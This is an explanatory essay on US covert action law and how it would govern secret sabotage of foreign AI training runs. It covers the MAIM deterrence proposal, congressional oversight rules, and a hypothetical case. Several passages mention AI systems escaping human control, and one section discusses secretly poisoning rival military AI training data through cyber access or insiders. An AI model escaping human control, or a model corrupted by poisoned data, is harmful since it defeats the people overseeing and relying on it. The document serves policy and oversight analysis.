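# Covert Action Law and the Sabotage of Foreign AI Projects: Who Authorizes It, Who Is Told, and Who Can Object

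## Threats to disable rival AI projects, and the laws that would govern them

Covert action is activity by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Federal law requires the President to approve each action in writing and report it to Congress, under rules that Congress tightened after the intelligence scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. Covert actions in that era typically involved secretly paying foreign political parties or arming rebel groups. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that a government should threaten to disable any rival state's artificial intelligence project that looks likely to give its owner dominance or to escape human control. They say the government should be ready to carry out the threat, in secret if possible.

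A US operation to disable a foreign AI project would need approval, and someone outside the White House would probably have to be told. Who must approve it and who must be told depend on which agency carries it out and whether the United States intends to acknowledge its role. An intelligence agency would ordinarily need a signed presidential determination. The armed forces might act under separate rules, with notice to different committees of Congress. Other democracies have their own procedures, some involving ministers and some involving judges or parliamentary committees.

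### Why a training run is a target

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers feed data through the model while software gradually adjusts the weights until the model performs well. One continuous period of this process is called a training run. A frontier run is meant to produce a model that matches or beats the most capable existing ones, and it can last for months.

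Large AI training runs need a great deal of equipment concentrated in a few places. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the requirement at many thousands of advanced chips. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that a single large run cost as much as $400 million in 2024 and adds that costs have risen since. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that American data centers were reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips in use. Analysts at the Modern War Institute at West Point now class the largest of these sites as strategic assets that a country will have to defend.

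A government that wants to keep a rival from having a particular model has good reason to act before the training run ends, because the developer can copy the finished weights to many places afterwards.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest account of why a government might want to stop a rival's training run. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that a rival's attempt to build it threatens other states. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, meaning military power that even nuclear weapons no longer offset. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone. They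 cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

Hendrycks and colleagues give little attention to a less dramatic outcome, in which the rival finishes its run, keeps control and gains only a modest advantage. Their chart of possible outcomes includes something close to this, but their reasoning hardly depends on it. Anyone judging an act of sabotage needs to consider how likely that outcome is, because the case for acting rests on a forecast about a model that does not yet exist. A foreign government could act on the forecast without being sure of it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries, argues that foreign officials could become extremely concerned about a decisive American advantage even while it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible.

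### The MAIM proposal

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published a strategy centered on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to spy on and damage that the great powers already live under such a regime, whether or not they have noticed. They also recommend that states maintain the regime on purpose and improve their means of attack.

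The proposal includes an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to severe. It has five rungs.

| Rung | What Hendrycks and colleagues place on it | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's communications, devices and facilities | Nothing, if it goes well |
| Covert sabotage | Theft of model weights; hidden interference that degrades a training run | Perhaps a disappointing model or failing equipment, but no obvious attack |
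| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants | An attack, though not necessarily the attacker |
| Physical strikes | Military attacks on data centers or their power plants | An attack |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centers; threats against assets unrelated to AI | Open conflict |

The authors prefer the less escalatory options. They consider strikes on data centers probably unnecessary, and they want states to expand their stock of cyberattacks so that leaders need not resort to bombing. Covert sabotage appeals partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. A poor result has many innocent explanations, so an attack can do serious damage with few diplomatic consequences.

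Deterrence, however, also needs publicity. A rival has no reason to hold back if it does not know that others are ready to sabotage its project, so Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness must be common knowledge. They also want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. States would then openly threaten sabotage that they would not acknowledge carrying out. American law on secret operations deals mainly with the sabotage rather than the threat.

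A table in the paper sorts AI policy problems into tame and difficult ones. It lists preparing cyberattacks on data centers as tame, and defining escalation thresholds and signaling intent as difficult. The chapter on deterrence treats each government as a single actor and does not discuss which official would approve an attack or which legislators would learn of it.

Analysts dispute whether such deterrence would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites critical assessments by David Abecassis, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The legal questions arise whether or not deterrence works, since a President could order an attack on one foreign project without adopting the theory of deterrence.

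### The CNAS report of August 2026

Seventeen months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a mainstream Washington think tank, took up a version of the same question in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. One of its nine recommendations is a scenario exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first.

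An exercise is a modest request, and RAND has already run a series of them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these exercises, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis.

Press coverage made the report sound more warlike than it is. Wilkins (2026), in Futurism's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, opened with the idea that the United States should bomb Chinese data centers, but the passages Wilkins quotes are more measured. Stokes writes that a "laggard state" whose rival has AGI could attempt sabotage "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes notes that conventional munitions can destroy a data center, but also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead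 to war, according to the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

Stokes went somewhat further at an online event, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Stokes was calling for preparation, not an attack, but the remarks suggest that the evidence for an intervention would come from the same executive branch that wanted to carry it out.

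CNAS is more cautious than Hendrycks and colleagues about the stakes. Its report assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI exists or is imminent, but does not predict that it will arrive. CNAS argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance, because it would have to turn the technology into wealth and power and might not be able to. It also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct event that outsiders can observe. A President who wanted to act "just in time" might therefore have no clear moment to do so.

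### What states have done so far

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state secretly sabotaging a foreign AI project. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as their model for covert sabotage.

Accusations about AI mostly concern theft. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's awareness (Associated Press, 2026). China rejected the charge. Copying a model's abilities is different from wrecking its training. Even Mahmood's brief, which has Chinese sabotage in its title, documents theft at length but describes direct sabotage only as something that China "may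 soon" attempt. The only actual case of tampering in that part of the brief involves a Western researcher who, acting alone, planted a hidden weakness in a Chinese model in 2025.

Several open attacks on computing sites took place in 2026. Three days after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. These centers sold general cloud services to customers across the Middle East, so the strikes hardly count as an attempt to stop an AI project. DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) reports that both sides in the war struck data centers.

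The airstrike of April 6, 2026 on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is harder to classify. It destroyed the university's computing center, where staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. The university's president told reporters that the attackers had wanted to keep Iran from achieving AI technology, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. In *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026), a student who worked at the center said that most of its equipment was gone and that it had no military connection.

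Other evidence suggests a different motive. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) quotes a student newsletter that reported drone research in the damaged buildings, and notes that neither the United States nor Israel took credit. By then the war had damaged some thirty Iranian universities and research institutes, many with no link to AI. In an open letter to colleagues abroad, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) described the loss of servers and decades of research data but did not mention AI. If the president's first account of the motive is right, this was a physical strike on a foreign AI project, but nobody outside the attacking governments can confirm that account.

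No covert case has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. Sabotage that works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe would look like bad luck, and a developer that discovered it might keep quiet.

### Covert, clandestine and the people who hear of it

The law distinguishes between "covert" and "clandestine", though newspapers tend to use them as synonyms. In a clandestine operation, the government hides the operation itself, so that the other side does not learn that anything has happened, while covert action hides who is responsible. A listening device in a foreign ministry is clandestine because it is useful only while nobody finds it. A radio station that broadcasts under the name of an invented exile group is covert because everyone can hear it and only the sponsor is secret.

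One operation can be both clandestine and covert. If American operatives degraded a training run and its engineers blamed faulty chips, both the sabotage and its author would be hidden. If instead the data center suddenly shut down and its owners knew at once that they had been attacked, the operation would no longer be clandestine, but it could still be covert as long as the United States concealed its part. On the MAIM ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack overt when the damage is visible. American law instead defines covert action by whether the government intends its own role to be apparent or acknowledged, and it exempts several kinds of activity, including traditional military activities, even when that role stays hidden.

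A finding is the President's written determination that a covert action is necessary to foreign policy and important to national security. The House and Senate intelligence committees, which oversee the US intelligence agencies, normally receive findings. In exceptional circumstances, the President may inform only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders of the House and Senate and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. The defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, receive notices of military cyber operations.

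### Four tests of oversight

Four tests help in judging any procedure for approving secret sabotage:

1. Who outside the executive branch is told?
2. Are they told in time, while the operation can still change?
3. Can they stop it or change it?
4. Does anyone answer for it afterwards?

The members of Congress who receive a covert action finding have no vote on it, and a President may lawfully proceed over their objections. Officials who defend a secret program often say, perhaps truthfully, that they briefed Congress, but a briefing only gives members information. Members can protest in private or try to cut off the money in a later budget, which takes longer than many operations last. Secrecy rules keep them from taking the matter to the public or to most of their colleagues. A member who heard the plan and said nothing also has a personal stake in the operation's reputation, because investigators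 who condemned it would have to ask why that member kept silent.

Holding an official to account takes more than telling the committees about an operation. The official has to explain the decision to people who can check the explanation against the evidence and impose consequences for a bad decision, such as a public report, a lost budget or a lost job. This can happen without advance notice, as when an investigation uncovers an operation years later, and it can fail to happen even when the committees knew everything from the start.

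The justification for sabotaging an AI project is unusually hard to check. If the President orders an attack because a foreign model is predicted to be dangerous, and the attack succeeds, the model will never exist and nobody can examine it to see whether the prediction was sound. Investigators could still ask whether the intelligence supported the prediction at the time and whether anyone argued against it, but they would need records and permission to read them.

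### The example case

In a hypothetical case for applying the tests, a foreign developer backed by its government begins a 120-day frontier training run. It does part of the computing on machines it rents in a third country friendly to the United States, and some of its staff are US citizens. On day 20, US intelligence judges the run dangerous. On day 30, with 90 days of training left, the President approves a secret operation to sabotage it.

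This is covert sabotage, the second rung on the MAIM ladder. It involves no bombing or announced attack, and the President hopes the developer will never know. Several facts complicate it. The rented machines belong to a company that has done the United States no harm, and they are in a country whose government might reasonably expect a warning. Other customers may depend on the same building, as Amazon's did in the Gulf. The American employees keep certain legal protections against their own government while working abroad. The developer has state support but is not an army, which affects whether the Pentagon can treat the operation as a military activity.

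The judgment made on day 20 is a prediction about a model that is one-sixth trained, and the President has ten days to weigh it before deciding. A member of Congress who learns of the plan on day 31 can still argue for a different one, but an objection on day 120 can no longer affect the result because the run will have finished or failed by then.

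## Deciding which law a sabotage operation falls under

Before a President orders the sabotage of a foreign training run, government lawyers have to decide which legal category the operation falls under. Their answer determines whether the President must approve it personally, which committees of Congress learn of it, and whether they learn before or after it begins. *The Domestic Legal Framework* (Hoover Institution, 2020), by the law professor Robert Chesney, sorts the rules on military cyber operations into four kinds. Authorization rules divide decisions between Congress and the executive branch, process rules govern how the executive branch decides, transparency rules require the executive branch to inform Congress, and substantive rules forbid certain acts. Classifying an operation as covert action instead of military activity mainly changes which process and transparency rules apply.

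### The definition of covert action

Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers war and national defense, including most intelligence law. Section 3093 of that title, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action in subsection (e). An operation qualifies if it meets three conditions and falls under none of the exclusions that follow them.

To count as covert action, a sabotage operation must be an activity of the US government. The statutory definition does not single out the CIA, so an operation by the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Army can also qualify. *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* (Brecher, 2012) quotes Judge James Baker's description of the definition as "act-based, not actor-based". An executive order normally reserves covert action for the CIA, but the President can assign it to another agency.

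The operation must also aim to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. Sabotage of a training run would rarely fail this test, because the government would take the risk only if it expected the finished model to shift the balance of power. A lawyer who argued that spoiling one company's project changes no "condition" in a foreign country would be contradicting the government's reason for acting.

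Finally, the government must intend that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Because the test is intention, an operation meant to be hidden is still a covert action if a newspaper exposes it on its first day. An operation is not covert if the United States was always willing to admit its part, even if nobody asks.

The secret operation in the example case meets all three conditions, so it is a covert action unless an exclusion applies.

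### Spying, policing, diplomacy and routine support

The definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Watching a training run is therefore not covert action. Copying the model's weights would usually be intelligence collection too, because the theft gives the United States information and leaves the rival's project running, although Hendrycks and colleagues list it as covert sabotage. Degrading the run does not fall under this exclusion, because acquiring intelligence is not its primary purpose, though the operators may learn a great deal about the developer.

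Agencies do not need a presidential finding to collect intelligence, but they must report significant collection to the intelligence committees. They cannot limit that report to the Gang of Eight, as they sometimes can with covert action.

The definition of covert action also excludes traditional counterintelligence. In a 1990 report on the draft law, the Senate intelligence committee took the view that an activity does not count as traditional counterintelligence if it could significantly affect a foreign power's policies or actions beyond the ordinary aims of such work. Stopping a state-backed frontier training run would have such an effect, so it would not qualify under the committee's test, though a government might try to claim the exclusion if it accused the developer of copying American models.

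The law enforcement exclusion is also narrow. It covers the traditional activities of US law enforcement agencies and routine support for those activities. An FBI investigation of stolen trade secrets would qualify. Secretly sabotaging a training run because of what the finished model might do is not traditional law enforcement, even if the developer has also committed crimes.

Diplomacy offers a more realistic way around covert action law. The Senate committee understood traditional diplomacy as passing messages and conducting negotiations, and distinguished it from activities such as arms sales and financial transactions. In the example case, the United States could privately ask the friendly government that hosts the rented machines to have them switched off. That request would be ordinary diplomacy even if both governments kept it secret, but secretly paying an official to switch off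 the machines would not be.

The statute also excludes "routine support" for military activities. The committee's examples included false documents, foreign currency, communications equipment and property rented from owners who do not know its purpose. The committee would have required a finding for riskier help, such as recruiting foreign nationals to take part in an operation or secretly influencing officials in third countries. Recruiting an engineer inside the developer would count as riskier help. The exclusion also applies only when the support is for a military operation that the United States will publicly acknowledge, and the example case involves no such operation.

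### Traditional military activities

The exclusion that matters most for sabotage covers "traditional" military activities. Congress did not define the phrase in the statute, so its meaning comes from committee reports that legislators negotiated with the White House in 1990 and 1991. Chesney (2012) reconstructs this history in detail in *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*. Chesney thinks a dispute over the phrase's meaning is unlikely ever to reach a court, so these reports largely take the place of judicial decisions.

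The Senate intelligence committee first proposed to exempt almost every use of uniformed forces if the US role would be apparent or acknowledged at the time. Chesney points out that this exemption would have been redundant, because the definition of covert action already excluded acknowledged operations. The Pentagon objected that the bill might cover deception operations and some peacetime psychological operations that nobody had previously treated as covert action. House and Senate negotiators then offered to exempt unacknowledged military operations that accompanied or immediately preceded an open one. President George H. W. Bush vetoed that bill, mainly for other reasons, and he and Congress reached a compromise in 1991.

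Under the compromise, an unacknowledged operation can count as a traditional military activity if military personnel command and carry it out, and if open hostilities involving US forces are under way or "anticipated". Hostilities count as anticipated once the President or the Secretary of Defense has approved both the secret operation and operational planning for the hostilities.

The planning requirement is easy to meet because the Pentagon routinely plans for wars that may never happen. Hostilities can therefore count as legally "anticipated" many years before anyone expects them. Chesney could easily imagine lawyers treating almost any activity against computer systems in China as preparation for a future conflict.

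Another part of the 1991 compromise is harder to satisfy. The negotiators wanted the US role in the overall operation to be apparent or due for public acknowledgment, according to their explanation as reproduced in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a Congressional Research Service reference paper. They were thinking of secret steps toward an open action, such as slipping an agent into a country to prepare a hostage rescue. In the example case, the sabotage is the whole operation, so no open action follows. If a military team entered the data center and damaged equipment by hand, the compromise would give lawyers little basis for calling it a traditional military activity.

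### The 2018 rule for cyberspace

Congress created a separate rule for computer operations in 2018. Under section 394(c) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" counts as a traditional military activity for the purposes of covert action law.

Section 394 departs from the usual distinction between "clandestine" and "covert". It defines a clandestine operation by the intention that the operation "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is almost the wording of the covert action definition. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, concludes that the term includes deniable operations as well as undetected ones. A military cyber operation therefore falls outside covert action law because of the same concealment that would make a CIA operation a covert action.

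The legislators who negotiated the 2018 text said they wanted this result because lawyers had disagreed for years about whether secret military cyber operations needed a finding. Outside areas of active hostilities, that disagreement had limited the Pentagon to proposing operations it could conduct openly, on equipment traceable to the United States. They saw no reason to allow secret military activities on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in computer networks, and they complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on the question.

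The Pentagon's general counsel later said in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that the rule treats military operations to counter an adversary's cyber operations as traditional military activities, even when the armed forces conduct them in secret. But an AI training run is not a hostile cyber operation, so this description does not directly cover sabotaging one.

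### Whether stopping a training run fits the rule

Section 394 covers only military operations in cyberspace, so neither the CIA nor a soldier who tampers with a machine by hand can rely on it.

The section also classifies operations, but Congress specified that nothing in it authorizes specific ones. It applies to operations "when appropriately authorized", so permission has to come from the President's constitutional powers or from another statute. Congress has passed several narrower laws on cyber operations, covering attacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, campaigns against American critical infrastructure, and Mexican trafficking organizations. Each responds to an attack or a crime, and none mentions a rival's AI research.

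Section 394 also requires that the armed forces act "to defend the United States and its allies". The text lists responses to malicious cyber activity as examples but does not limit defense to them, so the government need not wait for an attack. The government has a serious argument that preventing a model from being built is defense if intelligence analysts expect the model to give its owner overwhelming military power or to escape human control, but not if they mainly expect the developer to win customers from American companies. Whoever judges the run "dangerous" on day 20 would therefore have to explain what the danger is.

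A clandestine operation must also satisfy one of three conditions:

- The armed forces carry it out as part of a military operation plan that the President or the Secretary of Defense approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by the President or the Secretary".
- It serves to deter or defend against attacks or malicious cyber activities aimed at US networks, facilities or other assets.
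- It supports "information related capabilities", which the section does not define.

The condition about defending against attacks fits the example case poorly, because training a model does not attack anyone's network. The government could reply that the developer's state would use the finished model to break into American systems. That argument is stronger because the condition covers operations that "deter" attacks as well as those that block them. But the government would still need to connect the model to an expected attack, and evidence that the model will be powerful does not show that anyone plans to attack with it. The condition about information-related capabilities seems to concern influence and deception, so it would apply only if the sabotage supported a campaign of that kind.

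The condition about operation plans is more promising, because a plan for war with the developer's country might well include disabling the AI that the country's forces would use. But the developer in the example is not an army, and the President wants to stop a model from being built, not to prepare for a war.

Lawyers could read the phrase "as directed by the President or the Secretary" as sufficient on its own, in which case any secret military cyber operation that the President orders would qualify. Or they could read it as describing one way to put an operation plan into effect, in which case the sabotage would still have to be part of such a plan.

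The broad reading fits the negotiators' wish to end the Pentagon's hesitation, but it would make the list of conditions pointless. Section 394 separately requires the President or the Secretary to authorize every clandestine operation, so if a presidential order also satisfied the list, the list would exclude nothing. The narrow reading fits the text better, and it is doubtful that the example operation qualifies under it. But executive branch lawyers make the decision, and the broad reading gives their client more freedom.

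Even if section 394 applies, the President does not have to use it. According to DeVine, an offensive cyber operation can be a covert action if the President signs a finding and follows the covert action rules. The government made a similar choice for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. It ran the raid as a covert action, even though military forces carried it out under their own chain of command and Congress had already authorized force against al-Qaeda.

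### The MAIM ladder in legal terms

The table below matches each rung of the MAIM ladder to its usual legal category. It also refers to the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The law also requires the President to end the fighting after 60 days, or 90 if withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress approves it.

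| Rung | Legal category | Who approves | Who in Congress hears of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Intelligence collection | The agency, under executive branch rules; no finding | Intelligence committees | Continuing duty to report; significant operations in advance |
| Covert sabotage | Covert action. Traditional military activity if the armed forces act in cyberspace and section 394 applies | President, by finding. Under section 394, the President or the Secretary of Defense | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight in exceptional cases. Under section 394, the defense committees | Normally before the operation. Under section 394, within 48 hours if it is legally "sensitive", otherwise at a quarterly briefing |
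| Overt sabotage | Same as covert sabotage if the United States hides its role; open military operation if it does not | Same as covert sabotage if hidden; President or Secretary of Defense if open | Same as covert sabotage if hidden; defense committees if open, and all of Congress if forces enter hostilities | Same as covert sabotage if hidden; within 48 hours or at a quarterly briefing if open |
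| Physical strikes | Open military operation. If unacknowledged, covert action unless the 1991 test for military activities is met | President, or commanders acting under orders approved in advance; finding if covert action | All of Congress if forces enter hostilities; intelligence committees if covert action | Within 48 hours of entering hostilities; normally beforehand if covert action |
| Broader hostilities | War | President, with approval from Congress to continue past the 60-day limit | All of Congress | Within 48 hours, then at least every six months |

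Sabotage on the "overt" rung can still legally count as covert action, because the victim may see the attack without learning who was behind it.

The War Powers Resolution's duty to inform all of Congress may rarely apply to cyberattacks. The Obama administration decided in 2011 that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it exposed American forces to little danger. Brecher applies the same factors to cyberattacks, which put no troops on the ground, and finds it difficult to imagine one that would trigger the Resolution.

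### Access obtained now for possible use later

Intelligence services may enter a foreign network long before anyone decides what to do there. They can use the same access to collect intelligence or to carry out sabotage, and Watford notes that an operator may move from one to the other in minutes or seconds. Williams (2012) argues that this overlap blurs the legal line between intelligence collection and covert action.

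Chesney illustrates the problem with an imaginary version of Stuxnet that sends back information about a facility and also lets the malware's operator damage the facility on command. The "primary purpose" test cannot classify the operation if the operator values both functions equally.

Wall (2011) argues that operations under military command are military operations, not intelligence activities, and also tries to distinguish spying from attack. In Wall's view, an intruder who leaves software behind to gather information is still spying, and the intrusion becomes an attack when the intruder takes control of the system or degrades its function. Wall accepts that this distinction depends on the intruder's intentions, which the victim cannot see. A congressional committee would not know those intentions either unless officials disclosed them.

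Suppose that in the example case the NSA entered the developer's network on day 5 to find out what the developer was building, which was intelligence collection. The President's order on day 30 gives the access a new purpose, so the lawyers have to classify the operation again. If officials already wanted the option of sabotage on day 5, the original entry is harder to classify. The general who ran the NSA when Chesney and Wall were writing also commanded US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and the same staff could be trained to work under either authority. Chesney found it strange that whether a President had to approve an operation might depend on a formal switch from one role to the other rather than on how dangerous the operation was.

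The Pentagon calls activities that set the conditions for a possible future mission "operational preparation of the environment" and classifies them as traditional military activities. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon used the label wherever there was "the slightest nexus" to some theoretical future operation, and that many secret activities escaped the committee's scrutiny as a result. The committee repeated the complaint in 2016. Watford rejects the suggestion that the Pentagon was evading oversight and blames a legal scheme that treats military activity and intelligence collection as mutually exclusive, even though soldiers have always done both.

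Section 394 has since strengthened the Pentagon's position. Congress expressly listed preparation of the environment among permitted military cyber activities and included "associated preparatory actions" in the definition of a clandestine operation. Brecher had argued six years earlier that routine support for anticipated hostilities could not plausibly include entering foreign networks years or decades before a conflict, but that argument is now much weaker for military cyber operations. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, concluded that the newer requirement for the Pentagon to report sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours would not change oversight of cyber preparation before conventional military operations.

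Chesney explains that a traditional military activity needs no finding, but that this exemption doesn't affect the separate duty to report intelligence collection. If military personnel use their access to a developer's network to gather intelligence, the intelligence committees should be told, whatever the Pentagon calls the operation.

### Conti's argument about corrupted training data

Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, has made the most direct argument for sabotaging AI under covert action law. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Conti proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI systems so that they perform badly. Conti contends that such operations fall "squarely" within Title 50. They aim to influence foreign military conditions, they conceal the US role, and they would require a finding and notice to Congress.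 Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical help from the Pentagon, an arrangement Conti compares to the bin Laden raid.

Secretly corrupting a foreign military's AI meets every part of the definition of covert action. It does not count as intelligence collection, because its purpose is to make a system fail.

Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Conti relies on a Pentagon manual that permits defense intelligence personnel to access and exploit foreign military technology under proper authority. That permission to study a system doesn't extend to damaging it, and covert action has to be authorized by a presidential finding. Conti also compares data poisoning to preparation of the environment, apparently to show that it fits established military doctrine. But if the comparison holds, it undermines the conclusion, because the Pentagon uses that category for activities it considers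 traditional military activities, which are exempt from covert action law.

Conti's larger omission is section 394. If Cyber Command corrupted the data through a computer network and the operation met the section's conditions, it would be a traditional military activity even though the United States hid its role. Conti shows that data poisoning can be a covert action, but the President may have a military alternative with less advance notice to Congress.

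Conti's argument is strongest for an operation that depends on people. Conti thinks a human source inside a laboratory or contractor may be the most effective way to corrupt data, though also the most complex. An insider's work may not take place "in cyberspace", in which case section 394 would not cover it. Recruiting a foreign insider is also the sort of support that the Senate intelligence committee thought should require a finding.

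The argument is also difficult to apply to a frontier training run. Conti recommends confining sabotage to systems with military uses, such as reconnaissance and targeting, and avoiding those that support civilian infrastructure. A general-purpose model might both do military planning and help run a hospital. Its military potential makes it easier to describe the sabotage as influencing military conditions, but the sabotage would also affect civilian users.

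### Private firms and allies

If the CIA paid a security firm to disrupt the training run, it would still be a US covert action, because the statute also covers operations that others carry out for the government. A finding must state whether the President expects a third party outside US control to fund the operation, take a significant part in it or carry it out on behalf of the United States. Contractors must follow either CIA regulations or written rules from the agency that employs them. Agencies must also inform the intelligence committees about covert actions that others carry out "for or on behalf of" them.

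Hiring a firm could also weaken the case for treating an operation as military. Under the 1991 compromise, an unacknowledged operation counted as military only if military personnel carried it out under a military commander. A contractor working alone on a Pentagon contract would not meet that test. Section 394 requires a "military activity or military operation", which is less specific, but a private team acting without military direction would be hard to fit within that phrase.

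Operations involving allies are harder to classify. If American officials plan an attack, pay for it and ask an allied service to carry it out, the ally acts on behalf of the United States. If the ally decides for itself to attack after reading an American intelligence report, it is probably acting on its own, and the United States has only shared intelligence. Many real arrangements would fall between these two. For example, an American agency might supply the target list and technical advice while the ally chose the date. The statute has no test for when such help becomes a US covert action, so a reviewer would have to ask who proposed the operation, who paid for it and whether it would have gone ahead without American help.

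### Secret operations that the government later admits

Covert action requires an intention to hide the government's role, so Ali says covert action law does not apply if officials do not intend to deny the operation. Ali cites an earlier article by Major Peter Combe for the view that an intention to acknowledge the operation at some future point is enough to take it outside that law. Other reporting duties may still apply.

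This reading would have an odd effect on deterrence. A President might want to sabotage a training run secretly and then reveal it, so that other developers take the threat seriously. On day 30 the operation would be as secret and as risky as any covert action. But if the President planned to announce it on day 121, Ali's approach would remove the need for a finding, and the intelligence committees might lose their advance notice because the public would be told later.

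The statute does not say how soon the government must intend to acknowledge its role. In 1990 the Senate intelligence committee assumed that acknowledgment would come at the time of the operation, but it was discussing military activities, and the later compromise replaced that part of its report. The law's purpose favors a strict reading, because a promise to acknowledge the operation afterward does not reduce the danger beforehand.

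If officials admit to an operation without having planned to, the admission does not change which law the operation fell under. The government publicly celebrated the bin Laden raid as soon as it succeeded, but Brecher observes that the covert action framework would have let the government deny its role if the raid had failed. A President who intends to admit a success and deny a failure should therefore sign a finding, because nobody knows at the time of the decision which will happen.

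### The Title 10/Title 50 dispute

Lawyers often call these problems the "Title 10/Title 50 debate", where Title 10 stands for military authority and Title 50 for intelligence authority. The shorthand is misleading because the Secretary of Defense has powers under both titles. The underlying disagreement is about whether secret operations with similar risks should follow similar rules, and which committees should supervise them.

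Chesney's main concern is that military and intelligence work increasingly overlap while the law still treats them separately. A secret military operation in a country far from any fighting can be as dangerous as a covert action, yet Congress may learn much less about it. Chesney proposed requiring the President, or at least the Secretary of Defense, to approve lethal operations in such places, and notifying the armed services committees through a process modeled on the Gang of Eight. Chesney was more cautious about cyber operations, suggesting that because the field was new, it might be wisest to let the executive branch experiment with its own approval procedures for a time while making sure Congress understood what it was doing.

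Wall sees less of a problem in the law itself. He thinks the two titles support each other, and that an operation under military command that follows an order from the Secretary of Defense is military even if it looks like something the CIA would do. He sees no legal or historical basis for the congressional intelligence committees to claim oversight of military preparations, and wants Congress to modernize its committee system. Watford largely agrees, calls the supposed divide between the titles obsolete, and would have the armed services committees oversee intelligence collection by military units. Both fairly point out that oversight by the armed services committees is still oversight by Congress.

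Brecher takes the opposite position on cyberattacks, arguing that covert action law should be the default unless Congress has authorized force against the target, and that the President should establish this default by executive order. The effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict and can spread to neutral countries. Brecher cites a military operation against militants in Iraq that reportedly disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. If members of Congress heard of such a plan in advance, their questions might lead officials to think harder about the consequences.

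Congressional committees also have an institutional interest in which law applies. In 2003 the Senate intelligence committee tried to narrow the military exclusion by requiring a finding for secret military activities in any country where the United States was also hiding the presence of its forces. The Pentagon resisted with support from the armed services committees, which stood to lose control of operations they already supervised. Congress rejected the change in the final legislation.

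Congress mostly sided with Wall in 2018, at least for computer operations. Laura West, whom Watford quotes, wrote that section 394 had "open[ed] the floodgates" to secret military operations in cyberspace. Watford welcomes the clarity but thinks the law still deals badly with operations that are both military activity and intelligence collection.

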